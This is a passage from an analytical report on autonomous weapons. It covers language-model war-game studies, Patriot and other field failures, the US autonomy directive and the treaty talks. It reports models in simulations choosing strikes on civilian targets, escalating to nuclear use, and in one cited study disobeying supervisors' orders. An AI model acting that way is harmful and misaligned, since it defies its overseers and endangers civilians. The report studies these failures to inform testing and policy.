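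The trials left this judgment to people. Testers had decided which aircraft was the opponent in the X-62A's dogfights, and soldiers had decided where they wanted a lane through the minefield. A robot's skill at navigating is not evidence that it will classify a suspect correctly, though it could help a force obey the law, for instance by getting the robot to a position from which it can see the suspect clearly.

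### Language models in simulated conflicts

Experimenters have tested decisions about force more directly by putting language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, in charge of imaginary countries. The models choose actions in words instead of steering a vehicle. Armed forces are more likely to use them to advise commanders than to control weapons, so these experiments are only indirectly relevant to combat robots. But they show how trained systems respond when a scenario changes.

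Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) ran war games with five language models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites similar results from a 2025 study of 12 newer models, in which some disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes, and models with better reasoning were not safer.

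Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, studied the choice of targets in 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 for each of three models. Each simulation lasted 14 turns and had six countries, all played by the same model. On each turn, a country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, which included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets such as a bridge or a power station.

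| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

In each simulation, six countries could take up to three actions on each of 14 turns, for a maximum of 252 actions. LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target at least once in most simulations, though these choices made up about 1.4 percent of its actions if the countries used all 252. Strikes also became more harmful as the conflicts went on. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target a casualty figure based on three historical attacks, and the average for the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. He uses these figures to compare models, not to estimate real deaths.

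The models in this experiment picked a hospital by name from a list, rather than mistaking it for a barracks. That is a worse sign of what the models will do than a mistake would be, but it is easier to prevent, because an engineer could bring the rate to zero by deleting the five civilian strikes from the list. Deletion would not work for dual-use targets, which the models struck far more often, because somebody still has to judge whether each attack is proportionate.

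Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Both sides moved at the same time, and each announced an intention before privately choosing an action. GPT-5.2 played cautiously in games without a deadline and lost all four against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight. Its typical peak on an escalation scale that ended at 1,000 rose from 175 to 900, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in every deadline game. In one, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on turn 19.

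An evaluator who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have judged the model restrained and approved it. This is another example of distribution shift, caused by a change in the game's rules. Payne concedes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. An accident rule also occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one. In his main text, Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars to that rule, but in some footnotes he describes them as the model's own choice.

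League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected the same pattern and did not find it. In their game, models played two nuclear-armed states, setting their own aims and writing their own moves. The models found ways out of a border crisis, even after League and Dawson gave one side more tactical nuclear weapons. They started using nuclear weapons only when that side received an explicit instruction to settle the dispute on its terms. League and Dawson ran each case just a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in more than one way, so they do not claim to know the cause. If they are right that the objective matters most, the problem resembles the boat race, because the instruction to win the dispute did not specify how much harm was acceptable.

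The largest study so far measured how repeatable such answers are. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, shuffling the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, a model's five answers all agreed for only 43 percent of prompts. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

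The 43 percent figure makes the models seem less consistent than they are. If a model gives its preferred answer with probability q each time, it gives that answer five times running with probability q⁵, which is 0.43 when q is about 0.84. Some of the variation also comes from the setting Jensen and colleagues used, which makes the models choose among likely answers partly at random. A user could reduce this randomness, but that would make a model more repeatable without making it more restrained. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, and it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

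The country being advised had a larger effect than added sentences about survival and nuclear strikes. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and about 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because the two states have different nuclear policies and an adviser might reasonably take those into account.

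### From the laboratory to combat

A single failure in a laboratory test can refute a claim that a system is reliable. The Minab test, for example, showed that Opus 5.5 does not dependably distinguish a school from the compound next door. Experimenters can also find out what triggers a failure by changing one condition and holding the others fixed, which is impossible in a battle. A commander who knows that a model becomes aggressive near a deadline can avoid using it for decisions with deadlines.

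Good results are harder to generalize. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 never started an all-out nuclear war in 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one in five, even for crises just like those in the game. Nobody knows how often a robot in a future war will meet smoke, crowds, unfamiliar uniforms or deliberate tricks, so testers cannot weight their results accordingly.

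In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) similarly recommends war games with language models as stress tests that expose failures, but denies that passing one amounts to a safety case. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Lin and colleagues proposed that robots should do better than soldiers, and testing this would also require people to take the same tests. Few experiments include human participants. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with those of their models, and they left open how consistent a model should be. Experts might also give different answers if they were shown the same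 scenario five times.

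## What field failures and combat use show

Lin and colleagues wrote that military robots had already failed on the battlefield. Their two main examples were armed robots in Iraq that had reportedly aimed at friendly soldiers without a command, and a robotic cannon that had killed nine South African soldiers and wounded 14. Later accounts give no sign that either machine had learned anything, so neither incident appears to be direct evidence for their argument that learning can make robots surprise their users.

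### Two incidents from 2007

The robots in Iraq were three TALON SWORDS, tracked vehicles of about 150 pounds that carried machine guns. They could drive to a map position by themselves, but they were not autonomous weapons because, as Lin and colleagues noted, a soldier fired the guns from a distance.

At a robotics conference in April 2008, someone asked Kevin Fahey, the Army executive in charge of ground combat systems, what had happened to the robots. "The gun started moving when it was not intended to move," he said. He also said that no gun had fired by itself, but that everybody had lost confidence in the robots. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) reported that a robot had apparently tried to aim at its own side, although in the remarks it quoted, Fahey did not say where the gun was pointing.

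*Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) reports that the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, and the Army's programme manager soon disputed that the Army had withdrawn the robots. Gizmodo reported that the manufacturer called the story about aiming at friendly troops "an urban legend". Lin and colleagues knew of the denial, and added that malfunctions during development and testing were admitted in later reports. The best-supported account is therefore that a SWORDS robot moved without a command at some point before deployment. Nobody has confirmed that this happened in Iraq or publicly explained the cause.

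No account mentions learned software, and the cause could have been a loose connection, radio interference or an ordinary bug. Fahey blamed haste, because the Army had ordered the robots under an urgent request that left no time for thorough engineering. This supports Lin and colleagues' fears about deadlines more than their fears about learning. Coded ethical rules would probably not have helped, because a program that checks each proposed shot has nothing to check when a turret moves and no shot has been proposed.

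The South African case is better documented, though it happened on a training range, not a battlefield. On 12 October 2007, soldiers at Lohatla were firing eight Oerlikon anti-aircraft guns at targets on the ground. The guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. It then swung left, along the line, and fired a burst that hit the crews of the other guns.

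Mosiuoa Lekota, the defence minister, gave this account to parliament four days later, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). He said the burst was 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second. That would be at least 120 shots a second, which is implausible for a gun of this size. A later report gives eight shells in two seconds.

Lin and colleagues called the cannon semi-autonomous, but Lekota said the crews had set all the guns to manual. In that mode, the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrel in place. In the electric mode, a computer keeps the barrel within boundaries the crew set in advance.

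Some people suspected software at first. Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, told ITWeb, a South African news site, that he had seen such a gun go out of control several times during trials. Testers had put up steel poles with a rope between them to stop the gun from swinging, but it knocked the poles down.

A military board of inquiry concluded instead in January 2008 that the link between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken (Semono, 2008, in *Lekota*). The board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. It also found that a pin had failed on a gun in another country and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

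*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the board and the police both ruled out a software fault and human negligence. Young still believed someone had been negligent, because the gun seemed to have lacked end-stops. End-stops are physical barriers that would have kept the gun from turning outside its arc and would have disconnected its electrical and hydraulic systems.

The failure was therefore in the hardware, though people may have contributed to it, and machine learning played no part. The gun also had a coded limit on where the barrel could point, which is the kind of limit engineers can most easily check, but the crews were using a mode that relied on a clamp instead. Even in electric mode, software might not have been able to hold the barrel after its gearbox linkage had broken. End-stops would have protected people better than any rule about whom to shoot.

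### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

The Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, would have been a stronger example for Lin and colleagues. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. In its automatic mode, Patriot fires unless a human operator stops it, so it is an autonomous weapon by the definition used here.

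The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery then sent it a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what an RAF board of inquiry found:

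- The classification criteria in the computer were very broad, because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and not on those Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave the crew no warning of it.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
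- The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The board also listed "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, but it used the word in an unusual sense, to mean that the human crew who decided to launch the missile were cut off from other people. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring unit's radio.

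The second shootdown was closer to a machine's decision. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had followed the system for more than 35 years, describes it in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the units in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before a launch. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but because the units were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F-18.

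Engineers had written the criteria behind both failures, so neither involved learning. According to Hawley, they had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There was little friendly traffic there to confuse with an enemy, and a commander facing nuclear attack would accept a high risk of error. The same approach was then used in the crowded skies over Kuwait. Programmers can thus cause something much like distribution shift when they move hand-written rules from a setting they suited into a different one.

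Software, hardware and the way people used them all contributed. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, faulted the encrypted IFF system, poor communication between air defence units, and an operating procedure that was "largely automatic". It recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agreed that the crews had trusted the system too much, but he doubted that supervision alone could fix this, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then intervening within a minute. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

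A rule against firing on friendly aircraft would have saved neither plane, because the computer had labelled one an anti-radiation missile and the other a ballistic missile. The crew that shot down the Tornado had complied with its rules of engagement. Programmers might have prevented the shootdowns by making the system refuse to fire in self-defence when it had no codes loaded for one of the IFF modes, or by narrowing the criteria to missiles that Iraq owned. Such limits restrict when the software may act on its own labels, but they could also leave a battery undefended against a real missile.

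Unusually, the Patriot case has several published counts, and they lead to very different failure rates. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, or 18 percent. The Defense Science Board reported 41,000 coalition flights, so Patriot shot down about one in 20,500. The board also estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the failure rate per observation is even lower.

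Each figure measures something different, and the first two are linked by the rarity of enemy missiles. Suppose a system fires on a fraction *a* of friendly flights and on every enemy missile. With 41,000 friendly flights and nine missiles, the share of its engagements that hit friends is 41,000*a* / (41,000*a* + 9). When *a* is one in 20,500, the share is 2/11. For the share to fall to 1 percent, *a* would have to be about one in 450,000. By the rule of three, testers would need about 1.35 million representative flights without a failure to support the claim that *a* is that low.

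People also made this kind of mistake in the same campaign. The Defense Science Board described a US aircraft that fired on a Patriot battery because the battery looked like an enemy missile site. Nobody can say whether pilots did better or worse than the machine without knowing how many such decisions the pilots made.

### Drones that may choose their own targets

The Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes, is closer to what Lin and colleagues had in mind. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported on its use in Libya a year earlier, during an offensive near Tripoli by forces loyal to the UN-backed government. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and retreating troops, and that operators had programmed the autonomous systems to attack without a data connection.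 *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an ICRC case study by Rešlová, reprints the passage.

Many news outlets took this to mean that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that such systems killed anyone. An article in The Verge that Rešlová also reprints applied the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to the retreating troops. In the panel's text, however, the phrase directly follows a reference to the troops' Pantsir air defence systems and appears to describe losses of those systems.

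It is also unclear whether the drones were operating without a connection when they attacked. The French site Theatrum Belli pointed out that the panel gathered its evidence mostly from a distance, through testimony and social media. It is hard to establish that a drone was acting alone unless someone intercepted its radio signals. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone specialist, told The Verge that the report "heavily implies" an autonomous attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more doubtful, noting that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles.

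Statements from the manufacturer, STM, do not settle the matter, because a company has reasons to stress autonomy to buyers and human control to critics. STM had advertised the Kargu-2 as using machine learning to attack vehicles and people. After the UN report, its chief executive denied that the drone attacked autonomously and said that an operator has to press a button, according to The EurAsian Times. In 2025 STM called a new version "fully autonomous", but that version homes in on radio emissions, which a drone can do without learned image recognition.

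Among these cases, only the Kargu-2 may have learned to recognise targets, if its advertising was accurate. It would have learned before use, since nobody has reported that it kept learning in Libya. Nobody has documented a failure, so there is no fault to assign to software, hardware or human use. The law allows attacks on retreating soldiers unless they have surrendered or been incapacitated by wounds. To follow that rule, the software would have had to detect surrender through the camera of a small, fast-moving drone.

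Older weapons show that a weapon can be autonomous without learning. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, circles for up to nine hours and dives onto any air defence radar it detects. Kallenborn notes that a child walking down a street will not be carrying a powerful radar, whereas an image classifier might mistake the child for a soldier. The Harpy can still hit a radar beside a school, so its simpler test does not remove the need to judge proportionality.

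Drone makers in Ukraine have added machine-vision guidance largely in response to jamming. Typically, a pilot flies the drone by video and marks a target on the screen. Software then tracks the target from frame to frame and steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link on the final approach. The last part of the flight is automatic, but the drone is not an autonomous weapon because the pilot selected the target.

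Some of these trackers use learned image recognition, and others may use simpler pattern matching. A tracker could jump from a tank to a civilian car that passes in front of it, and once the link is gone the pilot cannot stop the attack. A coded rule that makes the drone abort when its match becomes poor might help, but not if the pilot had marked the wrong vehicle. Claims that some drones also choose their own targets are hard to check from footage of a successful strike. Kallenborn observed that the Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether it is operating autonomously or under manual control.

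### What the record leaves out

Governments have withheld much of the best evidence. The Defense Science Board published only a summary of its Patriot report, and the full version is classified. According to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, a later South African defence minister confirmed that the Lohatla report was finished, but an opposition member of parliament was still calling for its publication.

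The Lohatla accident and both Patriot shootdowns led to formal inquiries, and in all three the victims were on the same side as the weapon. When a Tornado fails to return, its air force notices and an allied government asks why. If a Kargu-2 had hit a civilian lorry among the convoys in Libya, investigators would have been much less likely to recover the drone's data and publish the cause. Known failures therefore probably under-represent attacks on civilians, which are the errors that matter most for the duty of distinction.

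Most of the numbers needed to calculate failure rates are missing too. The Army sent only three SWORDS robots to Iraq, and the UN panel's account does not include the number of Kargu-2 attacks or how many hit the intended target. Even the Patriot figures come from a single 30-day campaign.

None of the documented failures involved a system known to have learned, and armies had little experience of using learned software to select targets. The failures therefore cannot show whether learning is safe or makes accidents more likely. They do count against treating every surprise from a military robot as a sign of learning, since a sheared pin and overly broad criteria were enough to kill soldiers and aircrew.

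In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, the ICRC said armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against certain types of military objects, for limited periods, in areas without civilians and under close human supervision. Those restrictions remove much of what makes an environment unstructured, so successful use under them is weak evidence of how a robot would perform on a crowded street.

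## What official reviews and rules concluded about unpredictability

Armed forces have had to write rules for autonomous weapons without a useful combat record of weapons that learn. Official reviews in the 2010s therefore focused on testing, and on how to examine such a weapon thoroughly enough to approve it.

### Why the early reviews worried about testing

In *Technology Horizons* (2010), the US Air Force set out the technologies it wanted to pursue. It expected large gains from autonomy, partly because autonomous systems could act faster than opponents who relied on human decisions. *Trust and Certification of Autonomous Systems*, an abstract, quotes the Air Force study's conclusion that engineers could already build highly autonomous systems, but that only relatively low levels of autonomy could be officially certified as fit for use, because suitable verification and validation methods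 were lacking. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does the job its users need.

Werner Dahm, the Air Force's chief scientist, explained the reason in a talk reported by Edwards Air Force Base. He called a highly adaptable autonomous system "essentially a near infinite system", which engineers could not verify the way they had verified earlier machines.

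For example, a controller that receives 50 yes-or-no readings has 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Testing a million of them a second would take about 36 years. If the controller also learns, its response to each input may depend on all its earlier experience. With only ten possible kinds of experience on each patrol, there are 10¹² possible histories after 12 patrols, and in principle testers would have to repeat the 36 years of testing for each one. Freezing the controller's learning would remove the need to repeat the tests for each history, but there would still be 2⁵⁰ inputs to test.

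Dahm's concern is close to Lin and colleagues' claim about learning, though "adaptable" covers more than learning. A planner that works out a new route when a bridge is down adapts too, even if people wrote all its instructions. His argument applies only to exhaustive testing. Engineers can still estimate a failure rate from a sample of cases, or prove that a program stays within a particular limit. The Air Force wanted to develop new methods of this general sort and did not propose to give up on adaptable systems.

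The UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011) covered ethics as well as law. The ministry wrote that academics had explored only tentatively when and where armed forces may use autonomous systems, and that the services were just starting to need real answers. It treated whether an action is legal as separate from whether it is morally justified, so a robot that obeyed the laws of war would not have resolved all of the ministry's concerns. The paper was a "joint doctrine note". Shields explained in *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11* that such notes go through less rigorous staff work than formal doctrine and may serve mainly to start a debate. The ministry has since withdrawn both the paper and the publication that replaced it.

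In the United States, the Defense Science Board recommended in 2012 that the Pentagon create test techniques for the unique challenges of autonomy, including training that builds operators' trust in autonomous systems. More trust is not always safer, since the Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their system too much. The board's 2016 *Defense Science Board Summer Study on Autonomy*, by David, Nielsen and Llorens, reported substantial operational benefits and potential perils. Autonomy could keep soldiers out of danger and improve the speed and quality of urgent decisions.

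According to the news site ExecutiveGov, the board again asked for new frameworks for testing, modelling and simulation. The repeated request suggests that the 2012 recommendation had not solved the problem. The board also proposed first uses for the Pentagon, including software that gathers intelligence on cyber threats, underwater vehicles that counter sea mines, and small aircraft that support ground troops. The first two would rarely have to make the hardest judgment a combat robot would face, which is telling a civilian from a combatant.

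JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed AI for the Pentagon in January 2017. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) quotes JASON's view that AI was the key enabling technology in a strategy to stay ahead of near-equal rivals. That judgment of AI's usefulness gave the Pentagon a reason to want the testing problem solved. *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a later plan by Porter, Bieber and colleagues for testing autonomous systems, judged that the Pentagon's broad studies of autonomy, including both of the board's, had only partly dealt with how to certify safety and performance.

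### What the US directive requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012, without waiting for better test methods. It replaced the directive in January 2023 with a revised version, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, described this as the first major update (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, thought the new version revised the policy without radically changing it.

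The directive requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, so a commander could exercise judgment earlier, for example by deciding where to switch a weapon on and for how long.

The department must test each weapon until it has "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt. Testers must also analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour, one of the dangers Lin and colleagues had described. The weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further input from its operator. Limits on time and area are among the easier ones for engineers to check.

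Under the directive, failures include human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The department must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's aims. The directive expressly does not require the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing.

The directive does not give a number for an acceptable level. The number would matter to testers because showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials without a failure. One of the under secretaries is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so figures may exist elsewhere. Without those figures, an outsider cannot judge whether the department has tested a weapon enough.

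### When a weapon's behaviour changes

The directive covers learning indirectly, without naming it, through rules about changes to a weapon. After a weapon completes its first operational tests, testers must check that any further change has not weakened critical safety features. They also look for new "operating states", or conditions the system can be in, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing can order extra tests of each one.

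Suppose a sentry robot has four states: watching, tracking, warning and firing. In the approved version, it can start firing only after giving a warning. An update that let it go straight from tracking to firing would change the list of possible moves between states, and the directive might then require new tests of the whole system.

A learned change could be more dangerous without changing that list. If retraining made the robot's classifier more likely to label farmers as fighters, the robot would still watch, track, warn and fire in the approved order, but it would do so to different people. Testers would have to catch this under the general duty to examine every change. As the satellite tests of Claude showed, a new version can differ greatly from an old one without having any new functions.

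The rules also cover frozen systems. Before a weapon enters service, senior officials must verify that someone is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, its input data and the way troops use it. An unchanged classifier may therefore need new tests if the enemy changes its uniforms. Monitoring is a sensible response to distribution shift, but it works only if someone finds out when the weapon has made a mistake.

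Online learning fits the directive poorly. On a strict reading, testers would have to examine the robot after each patrol, which would remove much of the benefit of letting it learn in the field. On a looser reading, officials could approve the learning process once, along with all the settings it later produces. Testers would then have to show that no likely course of experience could make the robot unsafe, a problem Dahm considered unsolved.

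The same ambiguity affects senior approval. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, enough to fall outside the approval. The directive does not settle whether retraining a network changes its algorithm in this sense. An engineer could argue that the algorithm is the same and only the numbers in it have changed, while a lawyer could answer that those numbers determine whom the weapon shoots.

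The department also requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram an AI system's algorithms on new data, so that they can correct unintended behaviour in the field. If a classifier starts mistaking ambulances for troop carriers in the middle of a war, a commander will want it corrected at once, but somebody also has to test the correction.

### Who has to approve, and what escapes review

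An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice, before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both rounds. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them in the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. They check the test plans in the first round, the test results in the second, and a legal review in both.

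Some weapons are exempt from these two rounds, though not from testing or legal review. They include weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. An autonomous weapon designed to attack people would need senior approval.

Patriot would probably qualify for the exemption for defensive weapons, even though it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The exemption depends on what a weapon is meant to attack, so it does little to guard against weapons that misidentify their targets.

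The deputy secretary of defense can also waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. The official in charge of the SWORDS robots said that haste had already caused trouble with them. A waiver would not cancel the separate duty to test, but senior officials would no longer check that the tests had taken place.

Outsiders know very little about how the reviews work in practice. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. In January 2023 a Pentagon official refused to say whether any had. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), also by the Congressional Research Service, reported that the US military had already used AI in operations in Iraq and Syria. Most military AI, however, is not an autonomous weapon and needs no such review. The absence of known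 reviews could mean that the Pentagon had proposed no weapon that needed one, kept the reviews secret, or relied on the exemptions, so the directive's effect on learning weapons is largely unknown.

### Pressure on the policy in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reported that the update was meant to account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions because people still could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

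The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a passage stating that in the future the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone would raise serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The official's response describes current practice, but the directive permits more.

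The department was also in a dispute with Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said the company had to allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth tried to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect against foreign sabotage. Anthropic sued.

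A model may be too unreliable for a use that is lawful. The Pentagon's directive requires a weapon both to pass a legal review and to perform well in tests. Anthropic's proposed terms would have excluded even a weapon that met both conditions. Claude's results on the images of Minab are a reason not to use that model to select targets now, but they do not show that every later model will fail.

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, took a position between the two. AP reported that he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, but that he thought people must first be confident it will deliver violence only where they intend. His condition is close to the directive's "sufficient confidence", and neither specifies how much confidence would be enough.

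### The proposal to ban unpredictable weapons

The ICRC favours a stricter approach. In November 2026 it repeated its call, first made in 2021, for states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. It also wants states to prohibit those that directly target people and to restrict all others, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Its reasons are mainly legal. People who struggle to predict and limit a weapon's effects will also struggle to obey the rules that protect civilians, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains.

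The scope of such a ban depends on what "unpredictable" means. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. If that uncertainty made a weapon unpredictable, the ban would cover almost every autonomous weapon, including the Phalanx. The ICRC presumably means something narrower, because it would restrict some autonomous weapons rather than ban them.

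A narrower ban could cover weapons that lack what UNIDIR calls technical predictability. The Harpy might then stay legal, because its operator knows it will attack a radar, though not which one. A drone that uses a learned classifier to pick out soldiers would more likely be banned.

Governments could still disagree about individual weapons. Suppose tests show that a drone mislabels one person in 2,000 in every setting the testers try. One government might call the drone predictable because it knows the error rate, while another might call it unpredictable because nobody can say which person it will mislabel. The treaty would need a threshold, as the directive does, and each state would probably have to apply it to its own weapons.

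The ICRC and the Pentagon nevertheless agree that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that there should be limits on where and for how long a weapon operates. The Pentagon relies on testing to establish that a weapon behaves as expected, and it is hard to see how anyone could show without testing that a weapon is predictable enough to avoid the ICRC's ban.

The directive and the ICRC's proposal differ on the most worrying weapons. The directive would allow senior US officials to approve a sentry gun that chose human targets by itself, provided its tests were satisfactory. The ICRC's proposal would make the gun illegal however well it performed, so its ban on targeting people does not depend on unpredictability.

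### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding.

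About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article that relays a Reuters report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. The UN convention under which the talks were held has 128 member states and works by consensus, so one objection can block a new measure.

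Opposition goes beyond those three. In its criticism of the 2023 directive, the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic listed ten countries that were investing heavily in such weapons and had consistently resisted a new treaty, including China, India, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom. Investing in these weapons gives a government an interest in avoiding a ban, though that may not be its motive. The American targeting doctrine suggests a military reason, the fear that rivals with faster weapons would have an advantage over a force that waits for human decisions. Whether that fear is a reason to support or oppose a treaty depends on whether rivals would obey it.

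The British government has acknowledged that it defines autonomous weapons differently from other states, according to Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*. Two governments could therefore sign the same ban and disagree about whether it covers a particular drone.

The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Over the next two years the experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. It pointed to a resolution approved by a General Assembly committee the month before, in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

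## Rules, learning or both: the ways to program ethics and their limits

Directives and treaties limit a weapon from the outside, but Lin and colleagues also wanted to build moral limits into the robot itself. They reviewed the main theories of ethics to see which ones engineers could turn into software, drawing mainly on *Moral Machines* (2008), by their consultants Wallach and Allen. Lin and colleagues wrote that engineers are good at building to a clear specification, but nobody has one for moral behaviour in general, or a single answer to whose morality a machine should follow.

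### Choices the designers foresee

A robot is operationally moral if its designers have worked out every choice it will face and programmed an acceptable response to each, leaving it no moral reasoning to do once it is switched on. The Phalanx gun comes close, because its designers decided in advance which radar tracks it should treat as incoming missiles.

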